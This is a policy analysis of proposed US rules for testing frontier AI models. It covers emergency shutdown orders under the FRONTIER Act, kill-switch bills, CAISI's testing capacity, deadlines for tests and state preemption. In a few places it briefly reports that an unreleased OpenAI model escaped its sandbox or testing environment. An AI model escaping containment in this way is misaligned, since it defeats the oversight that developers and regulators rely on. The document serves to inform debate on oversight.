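The government has already stopped a release without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive received a one-page letter from the Commerce Secretary about Mythos and Fable, which the company had released three days earlier. Trump had signed the order described in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) ten days before the letter arrived.

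According to Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, a critical commentary on the episode, the letter required Anthropic to obtain an individually validated export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those among Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so by midnight it had switched off both models worldwide. The government had held no hearing, invited no comments and published no rule that the company could have followed in advance.

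Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners when the government asked, so officials never had to send OpenAI a letter like the one they sent Anthropic.

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made in Lawfare. He argued that the episode exposed an enormous government power over frontier AI, with no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. His argument weakens the case for a condition that OpenAI and others attach to a testing law, which is that testers should not have the power to block a release. Even if a developer persuades Congress to accept that condition, officials may still block the model by other means, without the protections that a statute could have given the developer, such as a published standard, a hearing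 and a time limit.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law, however. They restrict foreign nationals, so a company that could verify citizenship might have kept selling the same models to Americans, including dangerous people. They don't require anyone to test a model first, so they don't help officials discover dangers. They also work only if the administration wants to use them. Because Anthropic complied and negotiated, it's unclear whether the letter would have survived a court challenge.

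### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give the Commerce Secretary explicit power to do what the June letter did indirectly. The process would usually begin with a developer's IVO and run as follows.

1. The IVO determines that a model lacks acceptable protection in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.
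2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. The Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
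5. The developer may challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. The Secretary could act without waiting for an IVO, including against smaller frontier developers, which don't need to have one.

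How often the Secretary could use this power depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material", and the thresholds for casualties and damage are roughly the same as in the state laws. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk even if the disaster itself is not near. A Secretary could argue that any model already capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen poses an imminent risk. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require signs that an attack or an escape was about to happen.

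The narrower reading would leave a wide gap, because findings below the threshold have much weaker consequences. Suppose an IVO reports that a model's safeguards are inadequate but that no catastrophe is imminent. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion of that answer, which goes to the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill penalises a developer that skips these steps, but not one that completes them and rejects the advice. The Under Secretary must write rules about when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close the gap, though the bill doesn't guarantee that they will.

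The bill would also make results binding through developers' own promises. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, including its process for deciding whether to release a model after a risk assessment. If a company's framework ruled out releasing any model above a certain danger level, releasing one would break the law. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day and an injunction. A vaguer framework would carry less legal risk, so developers would have an incentive to promise little unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks were strict.

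The Secretary would not have to act on an IVO's referral. The bill would require the Secretary to report to Congress twice a year on the orders issued, renewed or withdrawn, but the reports would not have to list referrals that led to no order. A Secretary who wanted to protect a favoured company could therefore leave a warning unanswered. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make that harder and add little work.

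The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This looks like a response to the June letter, and it gives developers a reason to support a statutory power to block. But the limit applies only when that kind of risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials could still use export controls and cite espionage or a more general threat to national security. To stop them, the developer would have to convince a judge that the stated reason was a pretext.

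### The Senate talks and the November proposals

FAI, a think tank whose commentary favours the FRONTIER Act, calls the Secretary's emergency power a unique provision, but a rival House bill introduced the same week would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Without that ability, a developer couldn't carry out an order to stop. Another page from Lieu's office reports that he cited the government's action against OpenAI and Anthropic models, along with an OpenAI hacking incident that week, and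 asked for "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue systems.

Senators came close to proposing their own bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were disagreeing again about how far the bill should go, but described it as still the most likely route to action that year.

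Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on 14 September that the negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. Under the duty of care, the Commerce Secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

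The Senate draft's duty of care could reach cases that the House's FRONTIER Act might miss. The House bill requires the Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the Senate draft would apparently require the developer, which has the most information, to show that its precautions were reasonable. The developer would then find it hard to ignore an unfavourable test result even if no disaster was near. But it's unclear from the reports what the Secretary could do if the developer's answer was unconvincing, or whether the power to block a release would depend on that.

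On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies. They called these measures the minimum they would expect, and did not include a power to block releases.

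Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried a more direct approach. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he planned to ask the Senate on 24 September to pass a bill requiring safety tests before developers release new models. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection had blocked it by 1 October and that Warner had promised to keep trying. Because a request like this normally needs the consent of every senator, the outcome doesn't show how many would vote for required testing.

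By then the wider talks had stalled as well. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that both senators had confirmed the committee would not act before the November elections. Cruz said he wanted to move forward but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

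On 18 November, soon after the elections, California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state. The next day, three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would combine civil penalties with "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill would also give developers due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors, two Democrats and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, were still collecting comments on the text.

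Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that such proposals assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe without defining the evidence that would prove one. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, made a similar complaint in October about who would trigger a shutdown and when. The complaint is fair to a short outline like the SAFE AI Act's, but less so to the FRONTIER Act, which names the official and sets out the procedure, although its definition of "imminent" leaves much to that official's judgment.

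| Proposal | Must a model pass before sale? | What could follow a bad result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Recommendations and published findings | The developer |
| Anthropic's optional measures | No | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on current ones in extreme cases | An agency or a court |
| Hassabis, once the tests prove reliable | Yes | The model stays off the US market | The standards body |
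| FRONTIER Act | No | Suspension or restriction if the risk is imminent | The Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not stated | An order to take emergency action | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Senate draft, September | Not stated | A block on unsafe models | Not settled |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not stated | Civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models | Not stated |

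### The case against a power to block

Opponents of a veto can argue that the tests are not good enough to justify one. Anthropic describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline, and METR could not find the limits of Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks. A developer could lose months of sales to a mistaken veto, whereas a mistaken recommendation would only embarrass it.

Hassabis has good reason to want reliable tests before passing becomes compulsory, but immature tests are a much weaker reason to deny the government any power to act on a danger that a tester has already found. Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous skill than at showing that it lacks one. A model that takes control of a realistic network has shown that it can, however crude the test, whereas a model that fails may have had the wrong tools or too little time. A clear demonstration therefore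 gives an official fairly solid evidence of what the model can do, although people may still argue about whether its safeguards would prevent misuse. If officials approve every model that passes a weak test, they will approve some dangerous ones.

The fear of political abuse is harder to answer. The June letter went to one company. An official with the power to block releases could use that power to punish a firm that had criticised the president or to help a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to a single cabinet member, the Secretary, who would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. If the Secretary had published methods for judging the risk, a final order would have to include an assessment that applied them. Without published methods, the order wouldn't need this assessment.

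Court review would help, but under the FRONTIER Act it might come late. Except for constitutional claims, no court could hear a challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a developer could lose its newest product for up to 45 days without a judge reviewing the accusation against it. Anthropic's list includes a better arrangement, in which the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could still act overnight, and a judge would look at the evidence soon afterwards. The period would have to be short, but long enough for a judge to understand the tests.

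A veto could also slow down defenders. A model like Mythos is valuable to people who repair software, and every week they go without it gives more time to attackers who have another tool. For example, Anthropic's shutdown after the June order took the models away from security teams as well as from possible criminals.

The FRONTIER Act deals with much of this by allowing partial orders. The Secretary could restrict a model for certain people, uses or channels of access, or until specified safeguards were in place. Hospitals, banks and software maintainers could then keep using a model that the public couldn't. But officials who choose which companies get early access could grant it as a favour, so an order that set published criteria would be safer than one that named companies. The argument about defenders also applies mainly to hacking. Someone planning a biological attack would gain a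 lot from a model that could guide them through it, while doctors and vaccine makers could probably wait a few weeks for a version with better safeguards.

### When advice could be enough

Developers sometimes hold back models without being ordered to. OpenAI paused deployment after a model escaped its sandbox, and it halted the rollout of another on 28 September over safety concerns. These cases show that a company may act on a safety problem, at least when its own staff find it and control the fix. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an outside tester whose conclusions it disputed. OpenAI's restraint over GPT-5.6 doesn't settle this either, because the government had just shown that it could shut down a competitor's models.

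Developers are most likely to follow a tester's advice when it identifies a specific fault they can repair quickly. If a company learns that a certain trick defeats its bioweapon filter, it has good reason to spend a week fixing the filter. Developers are also more likely to act if customers trust the tester and will soon read the finding. A large corporate buyer might postpone a purchase because of a clear warning from CAISI, but probably not because of a technical disagreement it couldn't follow.

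A bad result is least likely to stop a release when the fault lies in an ability that makes the model valuable, the repair would take months and a competitor is about to launch. Hassabis describes the industry as locked in an "extremely intense, multilayered" race. A developer loses customers at once if it waits, but may never suffer the harm the tester warned about if it goes ahead. Its executives could sincerely persuade themselves that the tester was too cautious. A rule that applies to everyone can help even a well-meaning developer, because the developer would know that a competitor with the same result would have to wait too.

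A legislature that accepted OpenAI's condition could still discourage developers from ignoring warnings. It could require a named executive to explain in writing why the company released the model anyway, exclude models with serious unrepaired faults from federal contracts, and fine a developer in proportion to its revenue if the danger it dismissed turned out to be real. The prospect of lawsuits from victims would add to the pressure. Together, these measures might make advice sufficient for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer could still withdraw or restrict it after release if the warning proved correct.

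Fines would not be enough for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall the copies and the damage would be permanent before any fine was imposed. A law needs to include a power to block those releases at least until the developer has answered a serious finding, even if it leaves every other decision to the developer.

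## Which models are covered, when the duty begins and what happens if testing runs late

A power to block dangerous releases doesn't help if nobody has tested the model. A developer can escape testing because the law doesn't cover its model, because the duty to test hasn't begun, or because the tester ran out of time.

### Three ways to decide which models count

The three developers with detailed proposals draw the line differently.

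| Proposal | What brings a model under the rules | Models used only inside the company | Updates to released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its developer trains models with more than 10^25 operations, and has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | In the six-monthly risk report, if "substantially riskier" | New system card if materially more capable or less well guarded |
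| OpenAI | It is one of the "most capable" models | Periodic private assessments | New test above a threshold not yet set |
| Hassabis | It scores high enough on a set of benchmarks | No requirement to pass | Not stated |

Anthropic's rule is the easiest to apply, because a company knows how much computing power it used and how much it earned. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, so it covers smaller models. But a developer must also meet one of the financial tests. A startup that trained a model with 10^26 operations, earned $300 million and spent $800 million on research would be exempt, whatever its model could do. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

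OpenAI gives no number for "most capable" and doesn't say who would choose one. If the phrase means the best few models at any time, a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen would drop out of coverage once better models appeared, although it would be no less dangerous. If it means any model above a fixed level of ability, the law would cover more developers each year as they caught up. Congress would have to choose the second meaning for the law to keep covering dangerous models. The choice also affects competition. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the required evaluations and audits a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier, and argues that their effect on newcomers depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

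Hassabis's benchmarks come closest to measuring the danger itself. They could cover a cheaply trained model, and he would apply them to open and closed models from any country. But somebody must test a model to find out whether the law requires a test, and Hassabis doesn't say who. If the developer does it, a half-hearted attempt could produce an honest but misleadingly low score. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software and tools around it, and that evaluators have to experiment to find the best combination.

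A law could combine the approaches by requiring testing when either the developer is large enough or the model is capable enough. Large developers then couldn't avoid testing through low capability scores, and small companies with dangerous models would still be covered.

### Models used only inside the company

OpenAI would require CAISI's evaluation only before public release, and Hassabis would require a model to pass only before it went on the US market. A company could therefore use a new model for months to write code and run experiments without triggering either duty. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox had not been released, and a model can speed up AI research without having any customers.

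OpenAI's periodic private assessments would cover internal models, but the blueprint doesn't specify how often they would happen. CAISI would first have to write the standards and certify the assessors, so internal models might be among the last to get outside scrutiny.

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer's risk report would cover every model it offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. The developer would decide for itself whether an internal model is substantially riskier, and could use that model for almost six months before the next report was due. Anthropic says reports may need to be more frequent if AI progress accelerates. In November it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so six months already looks too long.

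A legislature could instead require developers to notify the tester and give it access as soon as their staff begin using a model above the threshold. Developers could keep using the model while they waited for the result, so the rule would cause little delay.

### Updates to released models

Developers revise their models too often for anyone to fully test every version, but testing only the first version would let a developer launch a low-risk model and make it more dangerous later. OpenAI asks for "clear thresholds" for when a revision needs a full test, and leaves policymakers to set them.

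Anthropic has a more specific rule for when a developer must publish a new system card. The developer must do so for a model that is materially more capable, in any of the four risk categories, than any it has deployed before, or for one whose safeguards are materially weaker than those of an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The second condition matters because a company can make a model more dangerous just by loosening a filter.

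Under the first trigger, ten small improvements might each fall short of "material" and still add up to a large one. A better rule would compare each version with the last one an outsider examined. Anthropic's triggers also apply only when a model becomes generally available. A limited release like that of Mythos in April would therefore not require a card, although the next risk report would have to cover the model.

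Publishing a new system card also doesn't trigger a new outside test. Anthropic's evaluator would review the company's latest risk report, and the framework doesn't require that review to finish before a release. This avoids most disputes about late testing, but a model could be on sale for months before the evaluator published an opinion of it.

### When the duty to test begins

OpenAI does tie testing to release, and attaches three terms about timing.

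1. The duty begins once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity".
2. The law sets a deadline for completing each evaluation.
3. If CAISI misses the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may release the model "without penalty".

The first term is reasonable up to a point, because an office that isn't ready would run poor tests, and its mistakes could discredit the whole system. But the blueprint gives no date and doesn't specify who decides when CAISI is ready. Congress could pass a testing mandate and then keep it from ever taking effect by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI asks for more funding for CAISI, so it doesn't appear to want this outcome, but the blueprint's wording allows it.

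Anthropic's proposal would require developers to engage a private evaluator within six months of enactment, whether or not the market was ready. Some early reviews would probably be weak, but they would produce some information, and developers would have a reason to help evaluators improve. A law that relies on CAISI could also set a date, begin with one model per developer each year, and let the Commerce Secretary postpone the start once by publishing the reasons.

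OpenAI's first and third terms both protect developers from delays caused by a lack of capacity at CAISI. If testing can't begin until CAISI has enough capacity, the right to release a model after a missed deadline should matter only if the workload later outgrows the office or its budget shrinks, either of which could easily happen.

### CAISI's budget, staff and output

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In May, the Institute for Progress put the office's funding at about $15 million because it included part of a $10 million loan spread over the 2025 and 2026 financial years, a period that ended in September.

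The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year, which began in October. It prepared that budget before Mythos appeared. The Senate's version of the funding bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a draft awaiting markup on 12 November. Roll Call reported in June that the bill to put CAISI into law would also authorise funding, but an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later.

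Outside estimates of what the office needs are much higher.

- The Institute for Progress estimates that $26 million a year would pay for a limited CAISI that could run basic evaluations, and $84 million for one that could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it.
- Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million a year to support mandatory testing.
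- The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged office costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

The Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate covers the tasks CAISI already has, which include studying Chinese models and writing standards, so it may be too low for compulsory testing. It is still more than eight times CAISI's current budget.

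That budget also limits staff. The Institute for Progress assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people if the office bought nothing else. Some staff have left. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In an office this small, losing even part of their time could delay tests.

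NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May, or roughly 20 a year since the first agreements in 2024. The total appears to include models already on sale, and it doesn't show how long each evaluation took or how thorough it was, so the rate may be less adequate for the handful of frontier developers than it sounds. ABC News noted that CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether it is testing more models or fewer.

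### How a queue lets models through

A small testing office can quickly fall behind. Suppose one team tests one model at a time and takes 30 days on each, so it completes about 12 a year. If five developers each make four releases a year that the law covers, the team has 20 models to test. Even if it is never idle, about eight of them, or 40 per cent, are released untested. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of CAISI's workload.

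At best, eight models go out unexamined. If the deadline is also 30 days, the team can meet it only by starting on the day a model arrives. If releases are evenly spaced, a new model arrives about every 18 days. Every second one arrives while the team is busy, so the team misses the deadline for it and ten models go out unexamined.

A second team raises capacity to 24 models a year, enough to test all 20 if they arrive evenly. But developers have reason to respond to a competitor's launch with their own. If all five submit a model on the same day once a quarter, two teams can finish only two of the five in time. Twelve models a year are then released untested, even though both teams are idle for about two-thirds of the year.

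| How the 20 models arrive | Deadline | Unexamined with one team | Unexamined with two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the year | 30 days | 10 | 0 |
| Evenly through the year | 60 days | 8 | 0 |
| Five at once, every quarter | 30 days | 16 | 12 |
| Five at once, every quarter | 60 days | 12 | 4 |

A longer deadline helps most when releases cluster, because testing teams can catch up before the next cluster. It can't make up for a shortage of testers, since one team can complete only 12 tests a year.

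CAISI could limit the damage by testing the most worrying models first, but it would have to use benchmark scores and the developers' own results to guess which models those were. A developer with something to hide could also submit its model just after its competitors did, when CAISI was least likely to get to it.

### The case for a deadline

Without a deadline, a review could outlast the model's commercial life. Sexton points out that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. An endless review has the same effect as a ban, except that the developer has no decision to challenge in court. Officials who wanted to punish a company could leave its model in the queue. CAISI's staff report informally to the White House, so developers have some reason to fear this.

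Slow reviews would also discourage small releases. If each new version had to wait a month, a developer would release its changes in larger batches, and testers would face larger jumps in ability. Customers would also wait longer for fixes, although a law could let a developer tighten its safeguards without a new test.

Defenders need new tools quickly as well. The Institute for Progress reports that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release. Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access to new models. If they could use a model while CAISI tested it, a late result would do them little harm, and there would be less reason to rush the public release for their sake.

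These are good arguments for a time limit, but they don't show that the model should be released to the public when time runs out. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's rule makes testing weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. A missed deadline would deprive the public of the findings, which are the main pressure on the developer to fix anything, but the government would not lose a veto, because OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model even after a bad result. Release by default would do more harm in a system where models had to pass, because a slow tester would in effect pass every model it didn't test in time.

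### Repairs to release by default

OpenAI doesn't say when the review period would begin. If it began when a developer announced a model, the developer could spend three weeks of a 30-day review arranging access, then release the model because CAISI had run late. The phrase "other constraints" might well cover that delay. The period should start only once testers have a working version with reduced safeguards and the records they have requested, which Congress could require.

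Officials could abuse this rule by repeatedly asking for more documents. To prevent this, the law would have to list the basic items and give CAISI a few days to say what was missing. Under Anthropic's optional enforcement measures, a developer that caused the delay could face a penalty, whereas under OpenAI's rule it might gain an early release. But it would be unfair to penalise a developer for a delay that the tester caused.

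An extension would help when the tester is at fault for the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. In the illustrative example, where two teams test models that arrive in quarterly waves, another 30 days would cut the number of unexamined models from 12 to 4. CAISI should have to give written reasons and get only one extension per model, or the deadline would have little effect.

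Developers could also pay for more testers. Using the Institute for Progress's allowances for overheads, contractors and computing, a team of ten technical staff would cost about $4.5 million a year. If five developers split the bill, each would pay less than $1 million, or under 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which Anthropic's rules could begin to apply. The law would have to set the fees and require developers to pay them into a common fund, so that no company could threaten to withhold its share.

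More funding would not solve the problem immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the scarce resources are expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more, and secure computers for classified work. Running the tests takes relatively little computing power. Until CAISI could hire enough people, it could send some of the excess testing to licensed private testers.

If a test is still unfinished after an extension, the law could allow a limited release. The developer would keep the model on its own computers, with its safeguards on, and tell customers that CAISI had not finished testing it. The tests would continue, and the developer could withdraw the model if the result was bad. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have to wait for the result.

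OpenAI's own purchasing rule would add some pressure to finish testing, because federal agencies could not use a model released by default until CAISI or another recognised tester had examined it. A developer might argue that losing government sales was a "penalty" for CAISI's delay, so Congress would need to state in the law that it was not.

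## Whether federal or European rules must replace state requirements

Slow federal testing would matter less if states could require their own tests. OpenAI and Meta have favoured a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and in 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept European rules in place of the state's own. Anthropic would leave state law in place until Congress passes a law at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

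### Preemption, deemed compliance and harmonised laws

A company that complains about a "patchwork" of state laws may be asking for preemption, deemed compliance or harmonised laws. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can do this over a state's objections and doesn't have to replace the state's rule with an equivalent one. Under deemed compliance, the state keeps its law but chooses other regimes whose requirements it will accept in place of its own. Harmonised laws are separate state laws with matching requirements, so a developer can do the work once and satisfy them all.

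| Request | Who must agree | What happens to the state's law | How the state could change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Congress and the president | The state can't enforce it | It can't, unless the federal ban expires or Congress repeals it |
| Deemed compliance | The state | It remains, but a developer can satisfy it by following other rules | It stops recognising the other rules |
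| Harmonised laws | Each state | It remains in full | It amends its law |

A president can't normally override a state statute by announcement. Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and signed an executive order on a national AI framework a month later. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state AI laws would still take a bipartisan compromise.

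### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI's best-known request was for deemed compliance, which Lehane (2025) proposed to Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* on 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering S.B. 53. Under the proposal, California would treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the code.

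The letter mainly argued that California would otherwise duplicate work that the federal government and the European Union were already doing. It also argued that federal testers have access to sensitive information and expertise that a state lacks, and that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey state laws that burden their American competitors. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety.

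The request would have left a developer with very few obligations. A company can leave its CAISI agreement at any time, and no law fixes what the agreement must contain. Under the letter's terms, a developer would have complied by entering into an agreement, whether or not it then kept to it. A company could have signed, submitted one harmless model and withheld the next. Unless California had added conditions, the state would still have had to treat that company as compliant.

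California could have required the agreement to remain in force, so that a developer that withdrew would come back under state law. That would have given developers a reason to stay. But CAISI's testing and S.B. 53 serve different purposes. CAISI evaluates models for dangers to national security, mostly in private. S.B. 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A developer could have fully honoured an agreement with CAISI without doing any of these things.

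The letter's better idea is that states should encourage developers to work with the agencies best able to test their models. CAISI's tests can reveal more about a model than a published framework does, and a legal reward might have attracted companies that had no agreement with CAISI. But the reward should depend on what a developer submits. California could have excused a company from a state test whenever CAISI finished an equivalent one on the same model with the same access.

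If legislators had kept the outside evaluation requirement that S.B. 53 briefly contained and had also granted OpenAI's request, developers could have avoided the requirement just by signing a voluntary agreement.

### The EU code's duty to use outside evaluators

Signing the EU code would have left more requirements in place. The code explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable of those models. Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

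A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. The second is if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, but the developer's own evidence largely determines whether two models count as similar. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is more worrying, because qualified evaluators are scarcest for the newest dangers. A developer also has little reason to help the market for evaluators grow if a shortage excuses it from using them. Signatories also choose their own evaluators, which has the same drawbacks in Europe as in Illinois.

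Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, including through internal evaluation. The European Commission also couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act until August 2026, so for the first year after the letter, California would have been relying on a promise to a regulator that couldn't yet punish developers for breaking it.

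The EU has since moved to loosen parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules are separate from the obligations on general-purpose models, and the proposal didn't rewrite the code's commitment to outside evaluation, so it weakens that commitment little, if at all. But the EU can change a rule that California has adopted, and California's lawmakers would have no vote on the change.

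### How S.B. 53 treats federal standards

California included a form of deemed compliance in S.B. 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks after the letter. It applies only to reporting critical safety incidents and is much stricter than what OpenAI requested. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it works as follows:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
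2. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard declares this to the office.
3. The state then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it actually meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it breaks California law.
5. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, the office must withdraw the designation.

Under this system, a developer can report once, to the federal government, and California can still punish it if it doesn't. The state can also make a voluntary federal standard binding. A guidance document normally carries no penalties, but a developer that chose to comply with S.B. 53 by following one would break state law if it then ignored that document.

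A CAISI agreement wouldn't qualify, because it is a contract between an agency and one company, not a law, regulation or guidance document. S.B. 53 has no such provision for safety frameworks or outside testing. If California ever requires testing, it could copy these five steps and accept a federal test that is at least as thorough as its own. That would address most complaints about duplicated work without action by Congress.

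### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

By 2026 OpenAI had stopped asking to be excused from state laws and started praising them. Its June blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which states develop a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them nationwide. The blueprint named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the foundation. In August, after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its testing environment, the company asked California to strengthen S.B. 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation.

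Lehane said in July that, while Congress is deadlocked, states should pass laws that "mirror one another", which would create a national standard in practice. The laws would all include safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warned that adding to this list could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws.

This is a request for harmonised laws, and it does the public little harm at present. But a strict rule that states should copy each other would have ruled out the audit requirement, one of the elements OpenAI now endorses. Illinois would have mirrored California and New York, and Congress would have no such requirement to adopt.

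OpenAI's blueprint still calls for policymakers to preempt state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks" once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. States could continue to legislate on other subjects, including youth protection and electricity.

This wording could cause trouble because it would preempt state laws according to the risk they address, not the type of duty they impose. If Congress required audits for biological risk but no tests, a state law requiring tests for that risk would be preempted, even though no federal law required them. The phrase "in place" could also cause trouble, because it could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that the framework is working. Under OpenAI's own plan those dates could be years apart, because compulsory CAISI evaluations would wait until the office had enough capacity.

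### Anthropic's opposite condition

Most developers want federal rules to replace state requirements in exchange for accepting those rules. Anthropic's June framework, by contrast, says Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts a rigorous regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework.

Even then, Anthropic would let Congress override state rules only for specific functions that Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators or closely related reporting. Under its proposal, courts would resolve ambiguity in favour of the states and would not infer preemption from Congress's silence. State lawsuits would not be preempted either.

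This is the most protective position that any leading developer has taken, but its minimum standard is unclear because the framework's powers to restrict a dangerous model are all optional. If "the strongest measures" include these powers, Congress would have to give an agency power over releases before it could replace state law. If they don't, a federal law with audits, disclosure and fines for missing paperwork might be enough. Anthropic could clarify this by saying which of its enforcement options a federal law must contain.

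### Two federal preemption clauses

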